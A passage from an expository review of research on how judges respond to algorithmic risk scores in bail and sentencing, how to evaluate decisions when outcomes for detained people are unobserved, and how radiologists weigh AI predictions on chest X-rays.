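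Stevenson's original study of the law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases. Some increase was likely, because people in jail can't miss court. Kentucky later began releasing some people arrested for low-level offences automatically, without bail. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) estimates that this cut total hours in detention by 43% and raised missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. Automatic release covered a different group of people, but the drop in detention suggests that the 2011 law had a small effect partly because judges could ignore the default.

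A simple before-and-after comparison is reliable only if courts dealt with the same mix of people in both periods. The 2011 law changed the mix by requiring police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. People who would once have spent a few hours in jail no longer appeared in the figures, which left a larger share of serious cases. The release rate could therefore have fallen even if judges had treated everyone as before, so the 4-point rise may understate the law's effect.

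### What a recommendation adds to a score

Courts usually introduce a score and a recommendation together, as Dane County did, so it is hard to tell which one changes decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates their effects in Kentucky. Court staff there worked out each arrested person's score, from 0 to 24 points, and could tell a judge by telephone whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). Judges heard the risk level but not the points. From June 2011, a low or moderate level also came with a recommendation for lenient bail, Albright's term for bail that requires no money. The scoring formula stayed the same from March 2011 to June 2013.

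Someone with 13 points poses much the same risk as someone with 14, but after June 2011 only the first person's case came with a recommendation. Albright compared cases near this cut-off in four steps:

1. After the law took effect, people just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than people just above it. The recommendation can't take all the credit, because judges also heard "moderate" instead of "high", and people just below the cut-off were less likely to have a previous felony conviction.
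2. Before the law took effect, the gap at the same cut-off was 6.5 points. There was no recommendation then, so this gap reflects the other two differences.
3. Subtracting one gap from the other leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Only 16% of people with 14 points got lenient bail, so this is a relative increase of about 40%.
4. Some judges may not have heard the risk level before the law made it mandatory. The earlier gap would then understate the label's effect, and the subtraction would give the recommendation too much credit. Albright therefore looked at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had been using the level in about 80% of cases.

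If *L* is the full effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", the earlier gap contained only 0.8 × *L*. The effect of the recommendation is therefore

*R* = 6.2 − 0.2 × *L*.

*L* can be at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 8.1 points, so *R* lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Albright therefore concludes that recommendations increased lenient bail by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. That is about five or six more lenient decisions for every 100 people near the cut-off.

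The range from 30% to 40% accounts for uncertainty about the label but not for chance variation. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law took effect, so the estimates of the earlier gaps are imprecise, and so is the 80% figure calculated from one of them.

The method also requires that no other change in June 2011 affected people just below 14 points but not those just above. If the courts had opened a supervision programme that month for moderate-risk people only, judges might have become more lenient because of it, and the calculation would have counted that leniency as an effect of the recommendation. Albright left out the offences for which the law replaced arrests with citations, so that change should not have distorted the result.

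Albright used a difference-in-differences comparison with high-risk people to estimate the effect on the whole low- and moderate-risk group. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, or by about half. Part of that rise could have come from judges learning the risk level for the first time. But lenient bail rose by about as many points among people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to know that these people were low-risk, so the recommendation itself probably made the difference.

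The 15-point rise in lenient bail is compatible with the 4-point rise in releases because some people who no longer had to pay would otherwise have paid and gone home. The new decision saved them money but didn't change whether they were in jail. The two studies also covered somewhat different cases.

### Recommendations as protection from blame

Most Kentucky judges already knew the risk level, so a recommendation that only told them about risk should have made little difference. Albright argues that it made mistakes less damaging to the judges themselves. The public can blame a judge when someone commits a crime after lenient bail, but nobody can show that a judge was wrong to keep a harmless person in jail. A judge who has followed a recommendation can share the blame with the legislature that set it.

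In a simplified version of Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when

*p* × *B* > *q* × *D*.

Here *p* is the chance that the person will miss court or be rearrested after lenient bail, and *B* is the blame the judge would then face. Likewise, *q* is the chance that money bail will keep the person in jail, and *D* is the burden that detention would place on the judge. Suppose *p* is 0.2, *B* is 10, *q* is 0.5 and *D* is 3. The judge requires money bail because *pB* is 2 and *qD* is 1.5. If a recommendation reduces the blame from 10 to 7, *pB* falls to 1.4 and the judge chooses lenient bail, although the person's risk has not changed.

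The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they respected the law. They also had to give a reason for going against it, and some may have found it easier to agree, even though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Albright's results show that the recommendation did more than convey risk, but not why judges followed it.

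Protection from blame could also make judges harsher. Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. The calls came partly because the bail had not matched the man's risk assessment. If judges fear similar criticism, a recommendation to detain could lead them to jail more harmless people.

Whether following recommendations improves decisions depends on where officials set the cut-off. Kentucky's law recommended lenient bail in about 90% of cases, whereas judges had been granting it in 32%. A cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched the judges' existing rate. Albright measured how judges responded to the legislature's choice, but did not measure whether the people they released returned to court or committed new crimes.

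### Virginia: sentences changed but the totals did not

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To make room in its prisons, the state wanted to divert the lowest-risk 25% of nonviolent offenders. In July 2002, courts across the state began using a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. People with violent convictions were not eligible. If the score was below a cut-off, a ticked box on the front of the worksheet recommended an alternative such as probation or, for someone facing prison, a shorter stay in jail.

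Stevenson and Doleac conclude in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) that judges changed their sentences in response to the score, with no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. The figures below come from their 2019 working paper of the same title.

People just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than people just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. This comparison, called a regression discontinuity, requires that the two groups be alike apart from the recommendation. The probation officer or prosecutor who fills in the worksheet could undermine it by leaving out a few points for people they wanted diverted. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of this, as age, recent convictions and the sentence recommended by the guidelines did not jump at the cut-off.

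Stevenson and Doleac estimated the score's effect on all eligible offenders by comparing them with ineligible offenders over the two years before and after its introduction. Neither the incarceration rate nor the average sentence changed detectably. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores but rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. The state had asked only for leniency towards low-risk people, but judges seem to have been stricter when the score did not lead to a recommendation for leniency.

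New felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point. If judges had become better at incarcerating the people most likely to reoffend, crime should have fallen even with no change in the number of people incarcerated. Stevenson and Doleac also tried other measures and periods, and the most favourable results showed slightly fewer new felony charges over five to seven years. But sentences in that sample seemed to have grown by about 4%, and longer sentences could reduce crime even if judges were no better at choosing whom to incarcerate.

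Any other change that affected one group more than the other would distort this difference-in-differences comparison. If drug-treatment courts had opened in July 2002, for example, they would have affected mainly the eligible group, which included many drug offenders. Stevenson and Doleac found only one sentencing change that coincided with the score's adoption. That change gave prosecutors and probation officers easier access to juvenile records and applied to everyone. The two groups had also followed similar trends in earlier years.

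### Were the judges' departures mistakes?

Judges diverted only 44% of the offenders recommended for diversion, along with 16% of the scored offenders who were not recommended. They might have departed from the recommendations because they knew something about an offender's risk that the score missed. To test this, Stevenson and Doleac built their own prediction model, but its estimates did not explain the departures. However, the model used only recorded information, so it could not account for what a judge had learned from, for example, a defendant's progress in treatment.

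Age explained much more. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert people under 23 than older people with the same score and recommended sentence. But being under 30 adds 13 points to the risk score, more than the 9 points for having been incarcerated at least five times as an adult. Judges were also more lenient towards women and unemployed people.

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed the score strictly. Everyone below the cut-off received no jail or prison time. Everyone above it received the sentence that judges typically gave to people with the same score and recommended sentence, whatever their age or race. Stevenson and Doleac then repeated their comparison using these simulated sentences:

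| Change relative to other defendants | What happened | With strict adherence |
|---|---|---|
| **Under 23:** chance of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| **Under 23:** sentence length | +12% | about +45% |
| **Black defendants:** chance of incarceration | No detected change | +3.7 points |

The working paper's introduction gives 53% instead of 45% for the sentences of young people, but this doesn't change the conclusion. The result for Black defendants is less reliable, because it shrinks and loses statistical significance if low-risk people facing prison receive short jail sentences instead of none. According to the 2024 article, strict adherence would also have reduced incarceration overall. The simulation doesn't show what would have happened to crime, because nobody knows what the people who were in prison would have done outside it.

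Sentencing aims to prevent reoffending, but it also reflects how much blame a person deserves, and courts have long treated young people as less culpable because they are impulsive and still maturing. A judge may know that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still decide that prison would be unjust. An evaluation that scored this decision only by later convictions would mistake deliberate leniency for a failure to predict reoffending. This argument is weaker for bail, where the legal aims are court appearance and public safety, although Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be reluctant to jail young people there too.

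Other departures are harder to defend. Among people without a recommendation for diversion, judges were about three percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. After the score was introduced, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants' in the courts that responded most to it. Evaluators should therefore examine which people benefit from judges' discretion, and not assume that every departure is either a mistake or a wise decision.

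Judges may also have departed from some recommendations to protect themselves. Kentucky's trial judges face elections and Virginia's need reappointment by the legislature, so both have reason to fear releasing someone who then commits a serious crime. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders partly supports this idea. It could only raise the maximum recommended sentence, but after its introduction incarceration for rape fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges a "political shield" for leniency they already favoured. Several judges told them this, but the researchers could not test it directly.

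Many judges didn't rely on the score. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* found that Virginia judges varied widely in how much they used it and disagreed about its value. In a statewide survey cited by Stevenson and Doleac, about half said they always or almost always considered it, while 38% relied mainly on their own experience. One judge compared it to consulting a psychic. The score's influence seemed to decline over time. Even if judges had always followed it, crime might not have fallen much, because Stevenson and Doleac's best predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

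### A score introduced with other reforms

In June 2014, Mecklenburg County in North Carolina replaced an older bail score with the Public Safety Assessment, the score later tested in Dane County. The county also trained judges and court staff and changed its policies, and new leaders soon made further changes. In *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019) used 93,950 cases to forecast what would have happened without the reforms, much as the San Diego researchers did for sepsis deaths. Courts required money bail less often and detained fewer people than forecast, and there was no sign that missed court dates or new charges increased.

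This forecast can show the effect of the score only if nothing else disturbed the earlier trend, and the training alone was enough to disturb it. Most of the change also happened when magistrates first set release conditions, before staff had completed the score report, which suggests that the score contributed little. Redcross and colleagues conclude that seeing the report could have had at most a small effect on judges' decisions. The reforms as a whole may still have been a success.

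### How much do risk scores change decisions?

In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions modestly at best. Albright's figure of 30% to 40% is consistent with this, since it amounts to about five or six decisions in every 100 near one cut-off. The review covers mainly American research and did not search for studies systematically, so it may have missed some.

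The review's conclusion may not apply to newer AI, because most of the scores in use are simple statistical formulas. The review found only one advanced machine-learning system in use by courts or parole boards. The formulas also have limited accuracy. Given one person who will miss court or be rearrested and one who will not, common pretrial scores rank the first as riskier about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges would have better reasons to follow a more accurate score, but the Virginia results suggest that they would still depart from it when they had other aims. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little evidence about when departing from a score makes decisions better or worse.

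## Bail records: estimating what detained defendants would have done

To tell whether judges improve on a risk score when they override it, researchers need to know what people held in jail would have done if released. Court records don't show this, but researchers can partly overcome the problem where cases reach judges more or less at random. Such studies in two American cities suggest that algorithms rank defendants by risk better than most judges do, although in one city a minority of judges seemed to do better than the algorithm.

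### How the missing outcomes mislead

Let *Y*\* be 1 if a person would miss court after release and 0 if not, and let *D* be 1 if the judge releases that person and 0 if not. The court's records contain only

*Y* = *D* × *Y*\*.

*Y* records what released defendants actually did, but it is always 0 for detained defendants, so a careless analyst could count everyone detained as harmless.

An obvious remedy is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people of the same age, with the same charge and criminal history. This works if judges use only recorded facts, but they often know more. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, give the example of a gang tattoo that the judge can see but that no database mentions. Suppose 1,000 young defendants have identical records:

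| | People | Would miss court if released | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No tattoo** | 800 | 80 (10%) | Release |
| **Tattoo** | 200 | 120 (60%) | Detain |

In the records, 10% of the released people missed court. An analyst who applies that rate to the 200 detained people will predict that they would have missed 20 court dates if released, when the true number is 120. The analyst will also predict 100 missed court dates under an algorithm that recommends releasing all 1,000 people, when the true number is 200. Collecting more records of the same kind would not correct these errors.

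If the judge had detained people for an irrelevant reason, such as their clothes, the same remedy would have given roughly the right answer. The records alone can't show which situation applies.

### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) proposes a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between judges to avoid guessing what detained defendants would have done. Suppose two judges each hear 100 similar cases. The lenient one releases 90 people and the stricter one releases 80. The researchers take the 90 people the lenient judge released and use an algorithm to pick the 10 riskiest, whom it would detain. Of those 10, 6 missed court after the judge released them.

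| | Released | Missed court | Share of those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lenient judge** | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| **Lenient judge, then algorithm** | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| **Stricter judge** | 80 | 16 | 20% |

The algorithm detains only people whom the lenient judge released, so the researchers know what each of them did. The comparison is also fair to the stricter judge because both methods release 80 people. If the release rates differed, the method that jailed more people would tend to result in fewer missed court dates, even if it chose them at random.

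The method can't test a policy of releasing more than 90 people. The 15% also reflects the lenient judge's choices as well as the algorithm's, because the judge chose the first 10 people to detain. If that judge was unusually good at spotting danger from unrecorded facts, some of the benefit attributed to the algorithm will be due to the judge.

### What the New York records suggest

Kleinberg and colleagues studied 758,027 bail decisions by New York City judges between 2008 and 2013. They set some cases aside for a final test, trained an algorithm on most of the rest, and evaluated it on the remaining 110,938. The law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the algorithm predicted missed court dates. It used age, the current charge and criminal history, but not race. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed court.

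The algorithm ranked pairs of released people correctly about 71% of the time. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that its usefulness also depends on how well judges already rank people. Even a weak algorithm could improve on judges who released people at random.

Some of the judges' decisions were surprising. They released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm considered riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have known about it and been reluctant to jail anyone. To tell these explanations apart, Kleinberg and colleagues used contraction. They sorted judges into five groups by leniency, comparing only judges who worked in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week, where cases were similar on average. The most lenient group released 83% of defendants. The table compares the other four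 groups with that one:

| | Extra people detained, per 100 defendants | Reduction in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| **What stricter judges did, on average** | 13.0 | 18.7% |
| **Algorithm, with as many extra detentions** | 13.0 | 32.9% |
| **Algorithm, with the same reduction** | 6.3 | 18.7% |

If the stricter judges had merely been less willing to take risks, their extra detentions should have come from the riskiest people the lenient judges released. The second most lenient group could have made all of its extra detentions from among the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of them came from that 12%.

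Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated letting the algorithm make every decision. It could have released as many people as the judges did with about 25% fewer missed court dates, or detained 42% fewer people with the same number of missed court dates. These larger claims are less certain than the contraction results, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges had detained. The researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from released people with similar records, so the tattoo problem applies here too.

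They therefore tried a very pessimistic assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges detained would have missed court. This still left about 14% fewer missed court dates (58% of the reduction originally estimated), or about 19% fewer people detained (44% of the original reduction). Most of the reduction in missed court dates came from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are known.

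### Could the judges have had good reasons?

Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether the most lenient judges were better at using unrecorded facts. If they were, the people they released should have been safer than people with similar records whom stricter judges released. The researchers found no such difference, so the lenient judges' skill probably didn't inflate the algorithm's results under contraction.

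Detaining people by their predicted risk of missing court, while releasing as many people as the judges did, would also have cut rearrests by 11% and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13%. This matters because judges might have cared about more than missed court dates. Black and Hispanic people would have made up 90% of those in jail, about the same as the 89% under the judges. The researchers could lower that share with little loss in the algorithm's performance.

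The records did not include employment or family circumstances, so a judge who knowingly released a risky defendant because the defendant had small children would appear to have made a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues offer indirect evidence against this explanation for judges' apparent mistakes. In a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, eight of 16 judges received bail guidelines based on risk predictions, and their decisions moved towards the guidelines. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if the judges' decisions had already served their aims. This argument is weak because Kentucky's judges also followed recommendations that gave most of them no new information about risk, perhaps to protect themselves from blame.

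Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict which defendants judges would release, using only recorded facts and no data on who later missed court. For the same number of extra detentions, this imitation of the judges reduced missed court dates by 13.4%, compared with 9.9% for the second most lenient group of judges. This suggests that unrecorded facts, and whatever else influenced the judges, did more to worsen their decisions than to improve them.

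The researchers found similar gains in data on 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large American counties, where missed court dates and rearrests fell by about 19% at the same release rate. But those records did not identify the judges, so the researchers could not use contraction, and the result depends more heavily on estimated outcomes for detained defendants.

All these gains assume that the algorithm's decisions take effect. New York's judges already had a simple six-item checklist, so the study compares judges who had a weak decision aid with a stronger algorithm working alone. It can't show how judges would decide with the stronger algorithm's advice, which they might not follow. Virginia's judges, for example, diverted fewer than half of the people their score recommended for diversion.

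### Do judges improve on the score when they override it?

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studied judges who already had a risk score and could override it. According to the 2023 working paper by Angelova and colleagues, the data cover 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The score recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release. Each case went to a judge working that shift, so judges on comparable shifts received similar cases.

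A judge who is more lenient than the score will override it even if she agrees with its ranking of defendants. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate:

1. They chose a cut-off and took everyone who scored at or below it. They needed to know what share of these people would miss court or be arrested again if all of them were released.
2. Because judges received similar cases, a judge who released everyone in this group would reveal the answer. Few judges did, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people released. They drew a straight line through the points and extended it to 100%. For example, if misconduct is 13% for judges who release 80% and 14% for judges who release 90%, the line reaches 15% at full release.
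3. They repeated this for other cut-offs, which gave the score's expected misconduct rate at each release rate from about 70% to 100%.
4. They subtracted the score's rate from each judge's actual rate. A positive difference means that the judge's departures from the score made decisions less accurate on average.

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the score, with a standard error of 0.5. After allowing for chance, an estimated 90% of judges did worse than the score and 10% did better. Each judge's figure combines good overrides with bad ones, so the 90% is not the share of overrides that were wrong. It describes the judges as a group, because the data were too noisy to assess most of them individually. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

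The published averages show roughly how much depends on the missing outcomes. Among released people whom the score had recommended releasing, about 14% committed misconduct. The score would do no better than the judges if about 27% of the people detained against its recommendation would have committed misconduct. A rate that high is possible, but only if the judges were very good at spotting danger that the score missed. The study's conclusion therefore depends on the straight line, which implies a much lower rate.

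Angelova and colleagues also conclude that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. This is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. The estimated misconduct rate under random release is 14.7%, with a standard error of one point, and the actual rate was 15.9%. The estimate also implies that the people judges detained would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9% if released, even though judges detained people with high scores far more often. The judges may have been that badly misled, or the line may be somewhat too low at a 100% release rate.

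### What the better judges did differently

The better judges differed from the others in how they used information that was not part of the score. They did not follow the score more often, and both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way. The two groups were also similar in gender, politics and years of experience, though former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

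The weaker judges were harsher towards people without a telephone number or with an address in another state, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey of 28 judges, the weaker ones gave more importance to race than the better ones did, and less to mental health, drug problems and defendants' finances.

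These comparisons are only suggestive. The researchers put a judge in the better group unless they estimated at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the score, so the group probably includes some who did worse.

The better judges were also about 9 points more likely to impose conditions related to drugs or alcohol and 13 points more likely to require supervision, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If treatment or supervision prevented misconduct, the better judges may have done better because they helped people after release, not because they predicted more accurately who would misbehave. These explanations suggest different reforms, providing more treatment or improving judges' predictions, but the method can't distinguish between them because it assumes that a released person will behave the same way whichever judge makes the decision.

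### When judges differ in skill

Many studies that compare judges assume that a stricter judge detains everyone a lenient judge would, plus some others. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives a hypothetical example in which this assumption fails. Three judges each decide 1,000 negligence cases, and in 600 of them the person was negligent. The most accurate judge holds 590 people liable, 20 of them wrongly, while the least accurate holds only 510 liable, 180 of them wrongly. The judge who holds the most people liable also makes the fewest wrongful findings, so the judges differ in more than strictness.

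Angelova and colleagues can allow judges to differ in skill, but they must assume that skill doesn't vary with leniency in a way that changes the slope of their line. Suppose the true misconduct rate at full release is 16%. Judges who release 80% of defendants have a misconduct rate of 14%, while judges who release 90% are more skilled and have a rate of 13.5%. The line then reaches only 13% at full release, so the score looks safer than it is and the judges look worse in comparison.

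The researchers report that the better judges were spread evenly across release rates. This is reassuring, but they used the same line to identify those judges. A stronger check extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumes the best and worst cases for everyone beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the score. At lower cut-offs, there was usually at least one judge who released everyone, so this check left few outcomes to guess.

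Different priorities don't seem to explain the result either. The estimate was 91% when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. At least 74% of judges did worse than the score in separate analyses by defendants' race, age and education and by the seriousness of the charge. The law also barred these judges from considering anything other than the risk of misconduct.

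### Worst-case bounds

Many organizations have no random assignment, but an evaluator can still calculate the best and worst possible results. If a judge releases 80 of 100 people and 16 miss court, between 16 and 36 would have missed court if everyone had been released, because none, some or all of the 20 detained people might have missed it.

Such bounds are often too wide to be useful. When Angelova and colleagues applied them without using the random assignment of judges, they could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the score.

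Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, narrow the bounds by limiting how different detained people can be from released people with the same record. If *m* is the misconduct rate among the released, *s* is the share detained and *d* is the difference between the two groups' rates, the rate for everyone is

*m* + *s* × *d*.

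In the tattoo example, *m* is 10% and *s* is 20%. If the evaluator assumes that *d* is between 0 and 20 percentage points, the overall rate must be between 10% and 14%. But the true difference was 50 points, so the assumption is wrong and the bounds miss the true rate of 20%.

Evaluators can sometimes base the assumption on data. If several judges receive similar cases, the most lenient one leaves the fewest outcomes unknown, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses that judge to set the lower bound. Without such data, evaluators can calculate how large the hidden difference would have to be to change their conclusion. Rambachan and colleagues did this for loan applications to an Australian bank, which knew who defaulted only among people who had received loans. A credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. The researchers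 calculated how much applicants without loans would have to differ from those with loans for that gap to disappear. Readers can then judge whether such a difference is plausible.

More advanced statistics have not removed the need for assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only partial answers when decision-makers know more than the record contains. Its exact answers require, among other assumptions, that people with the same record are equally risky whether or not they were selected.

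### Patients who were never tested

Doctors create the same problem when they decide whom to test for a heart attack. Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied these decisions in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022) and, according to Rambachan and colleagues, used patients' later health in place of the missing test results.

Decisions not to test patients are easier to check than decisions to detain defendants, because someone in jail has little chance to miss court, while an untested patient goes home and may return with a damaged heart. If many patients whom an algorithm rated high-risk went untested and then fell seriously ill, their doctors probably missed something. Later illness is an imperfect substitute for a test result, since a heart attack may be new, and a doctor may have left a frail patient untested because treatment would have been too dangerous. Angelova and colleagues cite the study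 to support the view that most decision-makers may do better by strictly following an algorithm.

### Why Dane County's score did worse than the commissioner

In Dane County, following the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail for more people than the commissioner's decisions did. This is compatible with the findings from New York and the mid-Atlantic city, where algorithms seemed to do better than most judges.

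One likely reason is the threshold. Dane County's score recommended cash bail for about 36% of people, while the commissioner required it from about 25%. The other studies made the algorithm release as many people as the judges did. A hypothetical example with 100 people, 30 of whom would reoffend if released, shows why this matters:

| | Given cash bail | False positives | False negatives | All errors |
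|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Official** | 25 | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| **Score at its own cut-off** | 36 | 20 | 14 | 34 |
| **Score at the official's rate** | 25 | 13 | 18 | 31 |

Using the score at its own cut-off would burden more harmless people than the official does, but moving the cut-off to match the official's rate would produce fewer errors of both kinds than the official makes. The ranking of defendants is the same in both rows. Whether Dane County's score would improve in this way depends on how well it ranks people, and Danser and colleagues suspected that it ranked them poorly.

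The tools also differed in sophistication, but that probably isn't the main explanation. The mid-Atlantic score was a simple points system. In New York, a standard statistical formula also did better than the judges, and machine learning increased the gain by only about a quarter. It may matter more that the mid-Atlantic city developed its score using data on local defendants and updated it several times.

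The officials differed too. One commissioner decided most of the Dane County cases, and even in the mid-Atlantic city about one judge in ten did better than the score. The commissioner also heard from the lawyers before deciding. The mid-Atlantic judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing began, so they had less chance to learn anything useful that the score didn't reflect.

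## Chest X-rays: measuring accuracy when experts disagree about the truth

Bail researchers may not know what a detained person would have done, but they can tell when someone has missed a court date. For many findings on a chest X-ray, however, no practical test would show which radiologist was right. Doctors can confirm an enlarged heart, for example, only by imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy. Evaluators therefore often measure a radiologist's accuracy by agreement with other radiologists.

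In an experiment with 227 radiologists, AI predictions did not on average bring the radiologists' readings closer to a specialist panel's, although the AI alone agreed with the panel better than most of them did. Panels also make mistakes, and random mistakes make a real benefit look smaller. When the AI makes the same mistakes as the panel, a useless assistant can look valuable.

### The experiment

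In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited radiologists from companies that read images remotely for US healthcare providers and from a hospital group in Vietnam. The radiologists read old cases from a set of 324 Stanford patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It gave a probability for each condition without using the history.

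Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients once each, 15 in each condition, with the conditions in random order. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The last design can confuse the effect of AI with the effect of a second look. The other two designs guard against this, and the researchers found no sign that order affected accuracy.

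Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, provided the reference standard. They read every case with the patient's history and estimated the probability of each condition. The researchers averaged these estimates and counted a condition as present if the average exceeded 50%. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

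The AI ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but no closer, on average, to the panel's verdict. Seeing the patient's history moved their estimates 4% closer to the verdict, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. The researchers estimated that optimally combining an unaided radiologist's reading with the AI's would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists.

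### How the radiologists weighed the AI

The average conceals gains and losses. AI predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds).

The AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. Someone who combined the two sources correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologist's own view.

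Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply those odds by eight. The correct odds are then 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. With the estimated weights, she would say about 34%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found in a separate experiment that people underweighted AI advice.

Underweighting alone would only make the benefit smaller. The harm came from a second mistake, in which radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence although it was based on the same X-ray. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who has seen a worrying shadow puts the probability at 60%. An AI prediction of 30% based on the same shadow should usually lower her estimate. If she treats it as independent evidence, she raises her estimate instead, because 30% is higher than the 15%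 average. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the AI's prediction, taken at face value, pointed in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and that AI assistance made those readings less accurate.

Even so, 57 of the 104 radiologists who commented on the tool called it helpful, according to an AI model that the researchers used to classify the comments.

### What random mistakes by a panel do

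Suppose a yes-or-no reference standard is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the radiologist's. A radiologist whose true accuracy is *A* agrees with the standard when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = *A*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *A*)*e* = *e* + *A*(1 − 2*e*).

If the standard is wrong in 15% of cases and AI raises true accuracy from 70% to 76%, measured accuracy rises from 64% to 68.2%. The 6-point gain appears as 4.2 points because error in the standard multiplies every difference in accuracy by 0.7 (1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the standard's error rate). An evaluator who knows the error rate can divide by 0.7 to recover the 6 points, but the confidence interval widens in proportion. Detecting the gain takes about twice as many cases as it would with a perfect standard.

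Random mistakes in the reference standard distort results more when a condition is rare. Among 1,000 patients of whom 50 are ill, a standard that is wrong 15% of the time will label about 43 of the ill patients and 143 of the healthy ones as ill. A radiologist who made no mistakes would seem to catch only 43 of those 186 cases, or 23%.

Such mistakes could hide a small benefit from AI on the chest X-rays, but they would reverse one only by chance. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with other standards, including one based on the other participants' readings and one restricted to cases on which the panel was clear, and still found no average benefit. But every version relied on radiologists looking at the same images, so none could reveal a mistake that radiologists generally make.

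### When the panel and the AI make the same mistakes

In the next example, doctors decide 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The panel is wrong in 100 of them, and the AI gives the same wrong answer in all 100. AI advice helps the doctors correct 40 wrong answers in the other 900 cases but leads them to abandon 40 right answers in the 100 cases where the panel is wrong.

| | Right in the 900 cases the panel got right | Right in the 100 cases the panel got wrong | True accuracy | Agreement with the panel |
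|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | 630 | 70 | 70% | 66% |
| **With AI** | 670 | 30 | 70% | 74% |

The study reports a gain of 8 points, but the doctors are no more accurate than before. Adding more cases would only make this false gain look more certain.

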